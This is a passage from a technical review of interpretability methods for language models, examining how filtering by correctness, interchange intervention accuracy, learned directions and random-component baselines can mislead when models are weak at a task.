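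### Margins on the filtered set, accuracy on the full set

In *Empirical Margin Sensitivity*, Shreyas, Kembhavi and Moharir (2026) looked for important MLP neurons in ten models, six of them trained further for medicine. For each candidate neuron, they replaced the sizes of its output weights with their average, kept the signs, and measured the change in the correct option's margin over the strongest wrong one. They measured this change only on questions that the unmodified model got right, because the margin is positive on those and a drop has a clear meaning. For accuracy, they used every question and compared the result on each one before and after the intervention.

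If an intervention's effects on the margin are unrelated to the clean margin and average zero, filtering biases accuracy but not the average margin, which is a good reason to treat the two metrics differently. Suppose the clean margin is 0.5 on every question that passes the filter, and an intervention raises half the margins by 1 and lowers the other half by 1. The average margin is still 0.5, but accuracy falls from 100% to 50%.

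This holds only if the margin is measured against the same wrong option before and after the intervention. If the researcher switched to whichever wrong option was strongest after the intervention, random shifts would tend to lower the margin, because one of the wrong options would usually have moved up. Shreyas and colleagues keep the wrong option that was strongest in the clean run, so the drop they measure is a lower bound on the drop relative to whichever wrong option is strongest afterwards.

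When a model prefers the wrong answer, damage such as halving all the logits can look like an improvement, because it moves the negative margin toward zero. Filtering also prevents this by keeping only examples with positive margins, which halving the logits lowers. The drop may still have nothing to do with the task.

Some bias remains if the intervention removes the cause of a lucky answer. For example, a head might add 1 logit to option A on every question. Questions whose answer is A are then more likely to pass the filter, so ablating the head lowers the average margin on the filtered set. The head would look useful for answering questions, although it only favours a letter. Comparing how often each letter is the correct answer before and after filtering would reveal the problem.

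The medical study shows why both metrics are necessary. In two of the models, MedGemma and BioMed-L3, altering the selected neurons' weights raised the average margin on PubMedQA, a test based on medical research abstracts, by 0.018 and 0.026 logits. But when Shreyas and colleagues mean-ablated all the selected neurons, accuracy on the full set fell by 0.4 points in MedGemma and 3.3 points in BioMed-L3. From the margins alone, a reader could wrongly conclude that these neurons make the models worse at PubMedQA and that removing them would help.

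They therefore treat the result only as an effect on the margins of correctly answered questions. They suggest that the two results may differ because the interventions differ, and because the full set of neurons includes some that support the right answer on PubMedQA. A simpler reason for caution is that raising the margin of an answer that is already right can't raise accuracy. Any gain has to come from questions the model gets wrong, and the filter had removed all of those from the margin analysis.

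### Errors have mechanisms too

The main objection to filtering is that wrong answers also have causes, often consistent ones. Zhang and colleagues' view of mechanisms and the CMD score both reflect this objection. Mueller and colleagues mention that their tests for intermediate values could be extended to explain failures.

The early Pythia snapshot favoured the repeated name. Keeping only the prompts it answered correctly would discard two-thirds of them, including most of those on which this preference decided the answer. A study of the remaining third could easily miss the preference, even though it was the most important thing the model was doing.

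To study such errors, a researcher can filter for consistency instead of correctness. If the model gives the same wrong answer to reworded versions of the prompt, that answer is a stable behaviour, and the researcher can score an intervention by whether it changes the answer. If the wrong answer changes with every rewording, there is probably less to explain.

Failed runs may also contain useful information. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) tested this on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*. They had two models solve each problem step by step and saved the activations at every generated token. They then told the model to answer the same problem without showing steps, and replaced the activation at the end of that prompt with a saved one. Llama 3.1 8B solved 84.6% of the problems step by step and 8.7% without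 steps, so its accuracy without steps had plenty of room to rise.

At least one patch produced the right answer on 99.5% of the problems for Llama and 99.7% for Qwen 2.5 7B. Llama's step-by-step solution was wrong on about 200 problems, and patches from those failed solutions produced the right answer at least once on all but six of them.

These percentages are weaker evidence than they seem, because each problem gets many attempts. Mehrafarin and colleagues patched from every token of the solution at about half the layers, so a 150-token solution gives roughly 2,400 patches. If each patch had an independent 0.2% chance of success, at least one would succeed on 99% of problems.

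The share of patches that succeed is more informative. If we pick one correct and one incorrect solution at random, the correct one has the higher share 82% of the time. Mehrafarin and colleagues also replaced the activations behind successful patches with random vectors of the same size. Only 20.7% of those patches still worked, so most successes depend on what the activation contains.

It is less clear that the patched activation contains the solution. Patches from verbs and from the names of people and things often made the model write out its reasoning again, and they succeeded more often than patches from numbers, which tended to produce short answers. Some patches may have worked by prompting the model to reason step by step, giving it a second attempt at a problem it had failed. Keeping only failed solutions creates the opposite bias to keeping only successful ones, because a second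 attempt can raise a score of zero but can't lower it. Having the model solve the same problems step by step again, without a patch, would show how many of the repairs come from the second attempt alone.

Other researchers keep every prompt. In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) gave models a few facts about which points in a network are connected, then asked either whether a particular direct connection exists or whether a two-step path does. They measured how much mean-ablating a component lowered the correct answer's margin. They also measured how strongly a change in one component affected later ones, a measure that doesn't depend on the model's answer.

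In this part of the study, Gemma-2-9B answered 119 of 128 prompts correctly, Qwen3-14B 125 and Llama-3.1-8B 116. Mohapatra and Bassett kept the prompts that the models got wrong in the analysis. Every set of names contributes four prompts for each of the two questions, and removing the errors would have upset that balance. They had already considered performance on these tasks when choosing the models.

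Llama made only 12 errors, so including them makes little difference. If replacing a component lowered the margin by 5 logits less on prompts the model got wrong than on those it got right, including the errors would reduce the average effect by about 0.5 logits. In a model that was right on only 40% of prompts, including them would reduce it by 3 logits.

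## Interchange accuracy and scaling by task performance

A hypothesis about a mechanism can predict which answer a model will give after an intervention. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of these predictions that are correct. A model that often gets the task wrong usually has a low IIA too, so researchers compare IIA with task accuracy or use task accuracy to rescale it. In a weak model, lucky guesses can account for much of both scores, and a learned intervention can produce correct answers that the model can't produce on its own.

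### Swapping the carried digit in an addition

To add two-digit numbers on paper, we add the ones digits, carry 1 if the result is 10 or more, and add the carry to the tens digits. Suppose a researcher thinks a model works this way and stores the carry in certain activations. The researcher can check this in four steps with an interchange intervention, like the carry swap in Mueller and colleagues' tests.

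1. Run the algorithm on a base prompt, "17+25=". Since 7 + 5 = 12, the carry is 1 and the answer is 42.
2. Run it on a source prompt, "30+47=". Since 0 + 7 = 7, the carry is 0.
3. Run it on the base prompt again, but with the source's carry. The tens digit is now 1 + 2 + 0 = 3, so the predicted answer is 32.
4. Make the same swap in the model, by copying the chosen activations from the source run into the base run. If it answers 32, the model and the algorithm agree.

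IIA is the share of pairs on which they agree:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\text{model}(b_i, s_i) = \text{algorithm}(b_i, s_i)]$$

where both outputs are for base prompt $b_i$ after a swap from source prompt $s_i$.

A model that adds perfectly would have an IIA of about 50% even if the swap did nothing. If the ones digits are random, 45% of sums have a carry, so two random sums have the same carry about half the time. On those pairs, the predicted answer is the right answer to the base prompt, which the model already gives.

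If a model does the task perfectly, using only pairs with different carries ensures that a high IIA means the swap changed the answer. This doesn't hold for a weak model. Suppose a model never carries, and we copy a carry of 0 into sums with a carry of 1. It answers 32 to "17+25=" with or without the swap, and 32 is the expected answer after the swap. On such pairs, its IIA is 100% and its task accuracy is 0%. Reporting how often the patched answer differs from the clean one would show that the swap didn't change the answers.

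The model may also spread the carry over many neurons. Distributed alignment search (DAS) therefore learns which direction in the activations to swap. With a single direction $v$ of length 1, the patched activation is

$$h' = h_b + \big(v \cdot (h_s - h_b)\big)\,v$$

where $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the activations on the base and source prompts. This replaces the part of $h_b$ along $v$ and leaves the rest alone. DAS adjusts $v$ by gradient descent until the patched model gives the predicted answers as often as possible, while the model's weights stay fixed. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of addition in Llama, describes the general version, which learns several directions at once. The training rewards the same agreement that IIA later measures, so researchers have to compute IIA on new pairs.

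### Task accuracy as a loose upper limit

Task accuracy usually limits interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), because a swap moves one variable between runs and doesn't repair the rest of the computation. For example, suppose a model gets the carry wrong on 20% of sums and independently makes some other mistake on 10%. Its task accuracy is 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%. If a researcher copies the carry perfectly from random source sums, the copied carry is still wrong 20% of the time and the other mistakes remain, so IIA is also 72%.

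The limit is not strict. If the researcher takes only source sums that the model gets right, the copied carry is always right, and IIA rises to 90%. (Mueller and colleagues' filter, which requires right answers to both prompts, would raise task accuracy and IIA to 100%.)

IIA can also exceed task accuracy when the hypothesis predicts the model's mistakes. Suppose a model carries only when the ones digits add up to more than 10, so it answers 30 to "17+23=". A hypothesized algorithm with the same flaw could match the model on every swap.

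### Price ranges in Alpaca

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, applied IIA to a large general-purpose language model, and knew of no earlier study that had done so. They used Alpaca, an instruction-following version of LLaMA with 7 billion parameters. The prompt told it to say yes only if something cost between two amounts, such as 1.30 and 8.55 dollars, and otherwise no. They wanted a task that Alpaca did well and that needed an intermediate step, but mostly struggled to find one. Even with this task, they left out very narrow and very wide price ranges because Alpaca made errors on them. It was right 85% of the time on the rest.

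They tested four algorithms, each of which would solve the task perfectly. "Left boundary" checks whether the price is above the lower limit and stores the result. "Left and right boundary" stores the results of both checks. "Mid-point distance" stores the middle of the range, and "bracket identity" stores the range itself. For each algorithm, they searched for the stored values in 7 of the model's 32 layers, at every token from the first digit of the price onwards. They used an extended form of DAS that also learns how many directions to swap. They trained it on 20,000 examples and tested it on 1,000 others.

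For a baseline, they replaced the learned directions with random ones:

| Algorithm | IIA with random directions | Highest IIA with learned directions | Scaled IIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | about 0.50 | 0.90 | 1.14 |
| Left and right boundary | about 0.50 | 0.86 | 1.03 |
| Mid-point distance | about 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Bracket identity | about 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.48 |

The last column applies to these values the kind of scaling that Wu and colleagues used to colour their maps of layers and tokens:

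$$\text{scaled IIA} = \frac{\text{IIA} - B}{A - B}$$

where $A$ is task accuracy and $B$ is a baseline, here the IIA with random directions. Their description of the colours names two baselines, random directions and a dummy classifier that always gives the commonest answer. The choice matters. In another test the dummy scored 66%, and with that as the baseline the value for mid-point distance would fall from 0.40 to 0.21. The two boundary algorithms come out well ahead with either baseline.

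### The examples that Alpaca got wrong

Wu and colleagues then collected 1,000 examples that Alpaca got wrong and tested the left-and-right-boundary algorithm on them. Task accuracy was zero by design, but the highest IIA was 0.71. Across layers and tokens, the IIA values correlated at 0.84 with those in the main experiment. On examples that Alpaca got right, the highest IIA was 0.88 and the correlation was 0.99. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model uses the same mechanism for both kinds of example and may only narrowly miss the right answer when it is wrong.

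But zero is the wrong reference for the 0.71. When a swap should change the answer of a yes/no task, the predicted answer is the opposite of the right one, which is exactly what a mistaken model already says. On wrong examples, a swap that does nothing therefore agrees with the algorithm whenever the predicted answer changes. Let $f$ be the share of pairs on which it changes. Over all examples, a useless swap has an IIA of

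$$B = A(1-f) + (1-A)f$$

With $A$ = 0.85 and a baseline of 0.50, $f$ is 0.5. If swaps change the predicted answer equally often on the wrong examples, a useless swap would score about 0.50 there too.

The 0.71 is still well above 0.50, although it is the highest of many values. With 1,000 examples, the best of 100 useless swaps should reach only about 0.54. The correlation is better evidence because it shows that the layers and tokens that matter are mostly the same whether the model is right or wrong. It doesn't show that the model narrowly misses the right answer. The logit difference between "yes" and "no" in the clean runs would test that.

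### Random directions and an untrained model

Wu and colleagues added two checks after reviewers asked whether IIA was well calibrated. In one, they replaced the learned directions with random ones at layer 10, on the token where the boundary variables were clearest. This lowered IIA for the left-and-right-boundary algorithm from 0.83 to 0.53, so only the 30 points above this random baseline are evidence for the algorithm.

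Distributed alignment search (DAS) was also applied to the first layer of a LLaMA model with random weights, whose task accuracy was near zero. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) ranged from 0% to 69% depending on the token, and the highest value was close to the dummy classifier's 66%. DAS had found directions that made the untrained model output "yes" or "no" but did not distinguish between the two. It could make the model output "dog" or "give" just as well.

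In the untrained model, IIA fell to 0% on every test with changed prompts, and also when the learned directions were applied to a model with different random weights. In Alpaca, directions learned for one price range reached 95% on another. Those from the main experiment reached 83% when the prompt began with an irrelevant sentence, and 83% when it asked for "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no". The untrained model reached an IIA of 69% without any competence at the task, but its results on the changed prompts distinguish it from Alpaca.

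### Dividing IIA by task accuracy

When guessing contributes to both IIA and task accuracy, dividing the first by the second gives a misleading estimate of how much of the model's competence a hypothesis explains, even if task accuracy limits IIA. Suppose a model always answers some yes/no questions correctly and guesses on the rest, and half the swaps should change the answer. On guessed questions, the patched answer agrees with the algorithm half the time, whatever the swap does. We can compare three kinds of swap: one that does nothing, one that works on half the questions the model doesn't guess on, and one that works on all of them.

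| Task accuracy | Share of known questions on which the swap works | IIA | IIA ÷ task accuracy | Scaled IIA, with a baseline of 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | None | 0.500 | 0.53 | 0 |
| 95% | Half | 0.725 | 0.76 | 0.5 |
| 95% | All | 0.950 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 60% | None | 0.500 | 0.83 | 0 |
| 60% | Half | 0.550 | 0.92 | 0.5 |
| 60% | All | 0.600 | 1.00 | 1 |

In the weaker model, a swap that has no effect seems to explain 83% of the model's performance. Subtracting the baseline from both numbers gives the right answer in every row. The chance-corrected score makes a similar adjustment to accuracy.

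Scaling amplifies the noise in IIA when the denominator is small, just as a small clean-corrupted gap makes the fraction recovered noisy. The weaker model's denominator is only 0.10, so with 1,000 pairs, the standard error of IIA grows from about 1.6 percentage points to 0.16 after scaling. At a task accuracy of 52%, the scaled standard error would be about 0.8, too large for the score to be useful.

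The baseline also has to come from the same pairs as the IIA. The baseline was higher for two of the Alpaca algorithms because swapping their variables changes the predicted answer less often. A scaled value of 1 means that the patched model agrees with the algorithm as often as the clean model gets the task right. It doesn't mean that the hypothesis is complete, since the limit is loose.

### Maps that do the task for the model

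DAS swaps directions, so it assumes that the model stores variables linearly. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) dropped this assumption in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. They trained a reversible neural network, the alignment map, to convert a model's activations into new coordinates. They swapped some of these coordinates between two prompts and converted the result back into activations.

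One test used the two-name task and Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The hypothesised algorithm stores the order in which the names occur and uses it to choose the right one. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task. But with a non-linear map, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was 100% in models of every size before any training. In the 410-million-parameter model, the most complex map gave nearly perfect IIA at every stage of training, although the model only began to learn the task at around step 3,000.

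An untrained model can still preserve the information in its prompt, since different prompts give different activations. A flexible map can therefore recover what it needs from the activations, work out the predicted answer, and produce a patched activation that makes the model give it. Sutter and colleagues prove that some map achieves a perfect IIA for any algorithm and any network, provided that the network preserves its input in this way, that every answer is reachable from every layer, and that the network solves the task. (There is also a condition that the algorithm's steps can be matched to the order of the layers.)

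The proof has to assume that the model solves the task. Swapping a prompt with itself changes nothing, whatever map is used, so IIA on such pairs must equal task accuracy. A quick check is therefore to compare IIA on pairs of different prompts with IIA when each prompt is its own source. If the first is 100% and the second is only 10%, most of the competence comes from the map.

With linear maps, IIA roughly followed the 410-million-parameter model's task accuracy through training and came close to 100% only at the end. We would expect this if the map found something the model had learned. But IIA sometimes exceeded task accuracy, and Sutter and colleagues suggest that a linear map may also partly learn the task.

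### Learned directions that beat the whole activation

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, found such a case with a single direction. They used GPT-2 small and pairs of prompts that differ only in the order of the two names. Patching should make the model prefer the wrong name. They measured the fractional decrease in the logit difference,

$$1 - \frac{\text{logit difference after patching}}{\text{logit difference before patching}}$$

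and interchange accuracy, here the share of patched runs in which the model predicts the wrong name. All the patches were at the last token, in or just after layer 8:

| What they patched | Decrease in logit difference | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without the part that the MLP's output ignores | 13.5% | 0.2% |
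| Whole vector after the layer | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in that vector | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Patching the whole MLP activation slightly strengthened the preference for the correct name, but patching one direction within it removed almost half of that preference. In another test, a direction learned in an MLP with random weights had an even larger effect.

Their toy network shows how this can happen. It turns an input $x$ into three numbers, $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs twice the second plus the third, which equals $x$. The first number doesn't affect the output, and the second is always zero. If we patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along the direction halfway between the first two numbers, the activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 5. The patch has the expected effect, but only by changing the second number, which the network normally keeps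 at zero.

Makelov and colleagues prefer the logit measure because several components often share a job, so patching one of them rarely changes the answer. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), by the inventors of DAS, compares the 4.2% with GPT-2's task accuracy of 91.6% and concludes that the search found no relevant structure. It also rejects the word "illusion", because even the toy network's third number, which carries the signal, fails Makelov and colleagues' test. Removing the part of that direction that the output ignores eliminates 80% of its effect.

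The logit measure can detect a partial contribution, and the low interchange accuracy shows that the patch doesn't control the answer. In a weak model, however, the logit measure would divide by a logit difference that may be close to zero or negative.

### Whole-state patching as a reference

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, compare every learned direction with whole-state patching, which copies the entire activation at the same place and learns nothing. If $\Delta$ is the difference between the source and base activations and $w$ gives the change in output per unit of activation, then swapping along a direction $v$ of length 1 changes the output by approximately

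$$(w \cdot v)(v \cdot \Delta)$$

The effects along a full set of perpendicular directions add up to the effect of the whole state, $w \cdot \Delta$. One direction can exceed the whole only if the others together push the output back. For a single pair, the largest possible effect is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(w \cdot \Delta + \lVert w\rVert\,\lVert \Delta\rVert\big)$$

In the toy network, $w$ is (0, 2, 1) and $\Delta$ is (4, 0, 4), so whole-state patching raises the output by 4, from 1 to 5. Patching along the single direction with the largest effect raises it by about 8.3, to about 9.3, although the network outputs only 5 for the source input. Training that keeps rewarding a larger effect will tend to find such a direction.

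Tanyel and Ayvaz tested 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. Copying the whole final activation, just before the model computes the logits, shifts the output exactly as much as switching to the source prompt would. DAS with its usual training objective had a larger effect than this in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task, typically 1.6 to 3.0 times as large, depending on the model. When they instead trained DAS to match the effect of switching prompts, its effect was typically within 3% of that target, so most of the excess comes from the training objective.

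The comparison was repeated at 18,221 places throughout six small models. DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of them. At 4,300 places, DAS changed the output although whole-state patching had no significant positive effect, even in combination with another part of the same layer. Most of these changes were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of replacing the prompt.

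The excess also appears in accuracy, but only where whole-state patching makes errors. Patching the whole last activation gives the model's own accuracy on the source prompts. Of the 1,103 combinations with an excess, DAS was significantly more accurate than whole-state patching in 555 and significantly less accurate in 13. In 317, both were right on every pair, so accuracy could not show the excess. When the model is weak, accuracy can rise much further. If the model gets 60% of the source prompts right and a direction in its last activation has an IIA of 80%, at least 20 points come from the intervention.

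This reference suits experiments in which the predicted answer is the source prompt's own answer, so it doesn't suit the carry experiment. Copying the whole state from "30+47=" late in the model would tend to copy the answer 77, but the algorithm predicts 32. A learned direction that beats whole-state patching there may simply have isolated the carry.

### Simple maps, new prompts and untrained controls

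A defender of IIA can reply that these problems come from overly flexible maps and weak tests. Sutter and colleagues' results partly support this. When the test prompts used names absent from training, their non-linear map failed and IIA was low. Restricting maps to linear ones may also lose little. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model storing such a variable non-linearly, although it mentions neuroscientists who consider even arbitrary linear maps too permissive.

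These precautions are worth taking, but they don't remove every excess. Makelov and colleagues' direction was linear, and they tested it on new names, objects, places and sentence templates. Tanyel and Ayvaz still found an excess on new templates for the two-name task in all 13 cases they tested. Testing on new prompts exposes a map that has memorised its training examples, but not a direction that pushes every prompt towards the predicted answer in the same way.

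An untrained control has a similar gap. It shows how much IIA the search can produce without any learned structure, as in the Alpaca study. But even a trained model that can't do the task has learned things an untrained one hasn't, such as which activations lead to "yes" and which to "no". DAS could use what the model has learned to reach a high IIA that transfers to new prompts and disappears in the untrained model, without finding how the trained model decides between the two answers.

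## Comparing a component with randomly chosen ones

Ablating almost any part of a model does some damage, so a drop in score doesn't by itself show that a component has a particular role in a task. Ablating randomly chosen components gives an estimate of how much damage to expect from ablation in general, much as random directions provide a baseline for IIA. When the model is weak at the task, comparing the chosen components with random ones can hide a real effect or make a trivial one look extraordinary.

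### Choosing on one half of the data and measuring on the other

A careful comparison has four steps.

1. Split the prompts in half, and choose the components using only the first half.
2. Draw many random sets with the same number and kinds of components as the chosen set. Match them by layer and, if possible, by how active the components are or how much ablating them disturbs the model.
3. Measure the effect of the chosen set and of every random set on the second half.
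4. Report the difference between the chosen set's effect and the random average, along with the chosen set's rank among the random sets.

Without the split, noise alone can make the chosen heads look important. Suppose none of GPT-2 small's 144 heads matters for some task, and the measured effects are noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 logits. The five largest effects will average about 0.22. The averages of random sets of five will center on zero with a standard deviation of about 0.045, so the chosen set will lie nearly five standard deviations above them. On the second half of the data, the same five heads will average about zero. Real effects are often smaller in a weak model, which makes the choice of heads depend more on noise.

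The rank gives a Monte Carlo p-value:

$$p = \frac{k+1}{B+1}$$

where $B$ is the number of random sets and $k$ is the number whose effect is at least as large as the chosen set's. If the chosen set were just another random set, it would be equally likely to take any of the $B+1$ places in the ranking. The p-value therefore can't go below $1/(B+1)$, however large the effect. The limit is more severe when a study tests several chosen sets, because Holm's correction multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests:

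| Random sets | Smallest possible p-value | After correction for 12 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.048 | 0.57 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.12 |
| 250 | 0.004 | 0.048 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.012 |

A circuit's rank among random sets and its difference from their average can give quite different impressions. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) studies a small particle-physics model with 16 attention heads. A circuit of six heads, with the others masked, scored an AUC of 0.953. AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so chance is 0.5. Two hundred random sets of six heads averaged 0.869, with a standard deviation of 0.125. The circuit was only 0.67 standard deviations above that average, but eight of the random sets did as well or better, which gives a p-value of 9/201, or 0.045. Because AUC can't exceed 1, a perfect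 circuit would have been about one standard deviation above the average.

### Five heads in GPT-2 small

Huang followed most of these steps in the October 2026 study of GPT-2 small. In the main word-copying task, the model read four unrelated words, then the first three again, and had to give the fourth. It got 99.5% right, close to the ceiling, so Huang measured the fall in the log-probability of the right word instead of the fall in accuracy.

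Huang ablated each of the 144 heads on 100 prompts and chose the five with the largest effects. Three were in layer 0, one in layer 1 and one in layer 11. On 100 other prompts, Huang compared them with 1,000 random sets of five heads and 1,000 sets that had the same number of heads in each layer but contained none of the chosen five:

| Heads | Average fall in log-probability | Middle 90% of the random sets |
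|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 0.412 | |
| Random | 0.029 | −0.033 to 0.113 |
| Random, matched by layer | 0.051 | 0.001 to 0.098 |

A fall of 0.412 nats (natural-log units) lowers a probability by about a third. No random set of either kind matched the chosen heads, so both p-values were 0.001, the lowest possible. The ranking of all 144 heads was also nearly the same on the two halves of the data, with a rank correlation of 0.974. These results are strong evidence that the five heads matter more for copying than other heads do, including those in the same layers.

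Huang ablated the heads one at a time and averaged their separate effects within each set, so evaluating thousands of random sets took little compute. Ablating all five heads together could have quite a different effect, since some heads can compensate when others are ablated.

### A control task that the model can't do

A large effect on copying could still come from general disruption. To test this, Huang measured how much ablating the same heads lowered the log-probability of the correct answer on the addition task, and subtracted this from the fall on copying. A large difference would suggest that the heads are specific to copying. Huang compared it with the same difference for random heads:

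| Model and prompts per task | Fall on copying minus fall on addition | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, 200 | 0.139 | 0.078 |
| GPT-2 small, 500 | 0.056 | 0.274 |
| DistilGPT2, 200 | 0.492 | 0.001 |

The first result was suggestive, so Huang ran a larger version of the experiment once, after committing to report the outcome. The difference was smaller and the p-value larger. The evidence for specificity was much stronger in DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of GPT-2. Huang concludes that the heads chosen in GPT-2 small replicably affect copying, but that the evidence doesn't support a role specific to copying.

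GPT-2 small got 0.0% of the sums right, so it had no successful addition to disrupt. In the first experiment, the log-probability of correct sums fell by about 0.27 nats, which probably reflects something more basic, such as how much probability the model gives to a number after an equals sign. So the control can detect general disruption, but it can't show whether the model uses different heads for copying and for adding.

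With accuracy as the metric, any loss on copying would have looked specific to copying. Log-probability avoids this mistake but may understate the copying effect. If the chosen heads also copy numbers from the question, ablating them could change the probability of the sum, and subtracting that change would remove part of the effect.

A better control would be a task that the model does about as well as copying but that doesn't involve repeated text. If ablating the heads lowered performance on copying but not on the other task, the difference would be much easier to interpret.

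### What the random sets should have in common with the chosen set

Matching the number of components is easiest, but it often isn't enough. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026), MLP layers make up about 4% of the components of Llama-3.2-3B but as much as 41% of a circuit. Random sets of the same size would consist mostly of attention heads, and an MLP layer does much more computation than a head. Li and Subramani therefore match the kinds of component as well as the number.

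The definition of "random" can change the conclusion. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) measures the overlap between circuits in two versions of a model as the number of parts they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of the circuits. In one set of comparisons, the average overlap was 0.142, against 0.117 for random circuits of the same sizes (p = 0.100). When the random draw favoured parts with higher importance scores, the random average rose to 0.137 and the p-value to 0.387. Most of the apparent excess overlap came from both circuits favouring parts with high scores.

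Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, reports a case in which random heads did more damage than the chosen ones. Geneformer is a model trained on gene activity in single cells. Kendiukhov ranked its 324 heads by how well their attention matched known regulatory links between genes. The test was to predict which genes respond when an experimenter suppresses another gene. The clean AUC was 0.704, and ablation lowered it by these amounts:

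| Heads ablated | Highest-ranked heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0000 | 0.0029 |
| 20 | 0.0003 | 0.0071 |
| 50 | 0.0021 | 0.0002 |

Kendiukhov concludes from the middle row that the "regulatory" heads are less causally important than random heads, but the bottom row supports the opposite conclusion. Ablating 50 random heads also did much less damage than ablating 20, so the result seems to depend heavily on which random heads were chosen.

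The p-value for the 20 random heads was below 0.00000001, but it came from comparing one set with the clean model across 280 gene suppressions. It shows only that this set reliably affects the score. To find out whether random heads generally matter more than the highest-ranked ones, Kendiukhov would have needed many random sets of 20.

Matching the random heads to the top-ranked heads by layer could also change this result. The clean score of 0.704 is the same as the score Kendiukhov reports for the attention in layer 13, and ablating every head in layer 14 changed it by exactly zero. This suggests that the score depends only on what the model has computed by layer 13, in which case ablating a later head can't affect it. Attention matched the known regulatory links best in late layers, so many of the highest-ranked heads may be in layers too late to affect the score, whereas the random heads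 come from throughout the model.

### Random sets that differ widely from one another

*What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (Kadir and Sonntag, 2026) shows how misleading a single random set can be. Kadir and Sonntag studied models that answer questions about images, mainly Qwen3-VL-8B. Researchers often look for "visual heads" in such models by measuring which heads attend to the relevant part of an image. Kadir and Sonntag varied the question, the images and the token positions they measured attention from to get 12 sets of 100 heads. They compared each set with at least 20 random sets matched by layer.

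In one test, they forced the heads to attend to one picture in a grid of four. The score was the probability of the correct answer when the heads were forced to attend to the correct picture, minus its probability when they were forced to attend to a wrong one. Individual random sets scored from −0.34 to +0.84. None of the 12 chosen sets did significantly better than its random sets (the lowest p-value was 0.14).

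Two earlier studies of visual heads each used a single random set as the baseline. With this much variation, a chosen set that scores 0.15 could appear 0.49 better or 0.69 worse than random heads, depending on the draw. The spread also remained large among sets with the same number of heads in every layer, so many draws are still needed when sets are matched by layer.

In the other test, they stopped the heads from attending to the image. They measured how much this lowered the probability of the correct answer when the image showed the object in question, and subtracted the change when it didn't. Here the random sets had almost no effect. Two of the chosen sets scored 0.116 and 0.126, while their random sets averaged 0.002 and −0.001 with a standard deviation of 0.007.

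Kadir and Sonntag drew 250 random sets for these two because 20 could not have given a significant result after correction for 12 tests. Both beat all 250, for a corrected p-value of 0.048. Five other chosen sets also beat all their random sets, but were not significant after correction because they had only 20 each.

A random set may also do too little damage to be a fair control. Kadir and Sonntag therefore tested sets they expected to cause general damage, including whole layers and random sets of 200 and 400 heads. None scored above 0.025, which makes it much less likely that the 0.126 came from general damage.

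### How low competence distorts the comparison

When accuracy is at the floor, chosen and random components look alike whether or not they differ. If the model gets every question wrong and no ablation corrects any, every set has an effect of zero. All 1,000 random sets then tie with the chosen set, and the p-value is 1. This result depends on counting ties. A program that counts only random sets with strictly larger effects would find none and report a p-value of 0.001.

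Much the same happens when the model is just above chance. Suppose it gets 52% right on 200 two-option questions. Ablating the components responsible for its small advantage should lower its accuracy by about 2 points, to 50%. The standard error of its accuracy is about 3.5 points, so ablating a random set of components could easily produce a loss of the same size, even if it only changes the model's guesses.

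A trivial effect can also look extreme when the model is weak at the task. Suppose a model gets three of 200 open-ended questions right. The chosen set breaks one of these answers, and none of 1,000 random sets breaks any. The p-value is 0.001, although accuracy fell by only half a percentage point and the result depends on one question. The p-value accounts for chance in the choice of components but not in the choice of questions. A bootstrap over questions would show how fragile the result is.

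A narrow random distribution can have this effect in a competent model too. In a further test, Kadir and Sonntag hid either the relevant picture or another one from the chosen heads and compared the probabilities of the correct answer. The largest attainable difference was 0.716. One chosen set produced a difference of 0.381, more than half of that, and another produced 0.001. Both had a p-value of 0.010, the lowest possible with 100 random sets. The second set's effect was larger than those of the random sets but only about 0.1% of the attainable maximum.

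A paper therefore has to report the effect size next to the p-value, preferably as a share of the accuracy the model could lose. A model with 35% clean accuracy on four-option questions is 10 points above chance. If ablating the chosen set lowers accuracy by 6 points and ablating random sets lowers it by 1, the excess is 5 points, or half of that margin. An excess of 0.1 points would be only 1% of the margin, even if the chosen set had a larger effect than every random set.

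When a model prefers the wrong answer, ablating random sets of components can help show whether an apparent improvement is just the result of general damage, but only if the random sets do as much damage as the chosen set. In Al Mofael and colleagues' study of negation, ablating random heads had little effect, so the comparison couldn't show what an equally disruptive ablation would have done. One way to match the sets is to measure how far each ablation moves the model's output on ordinary text, for example with KL divergence, and keep the random sets that move it about as far as the chosen set does. Matching on the task's own prompts would be a mistake because it could remove the difference being studied.

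### Beating random sets is a low bar

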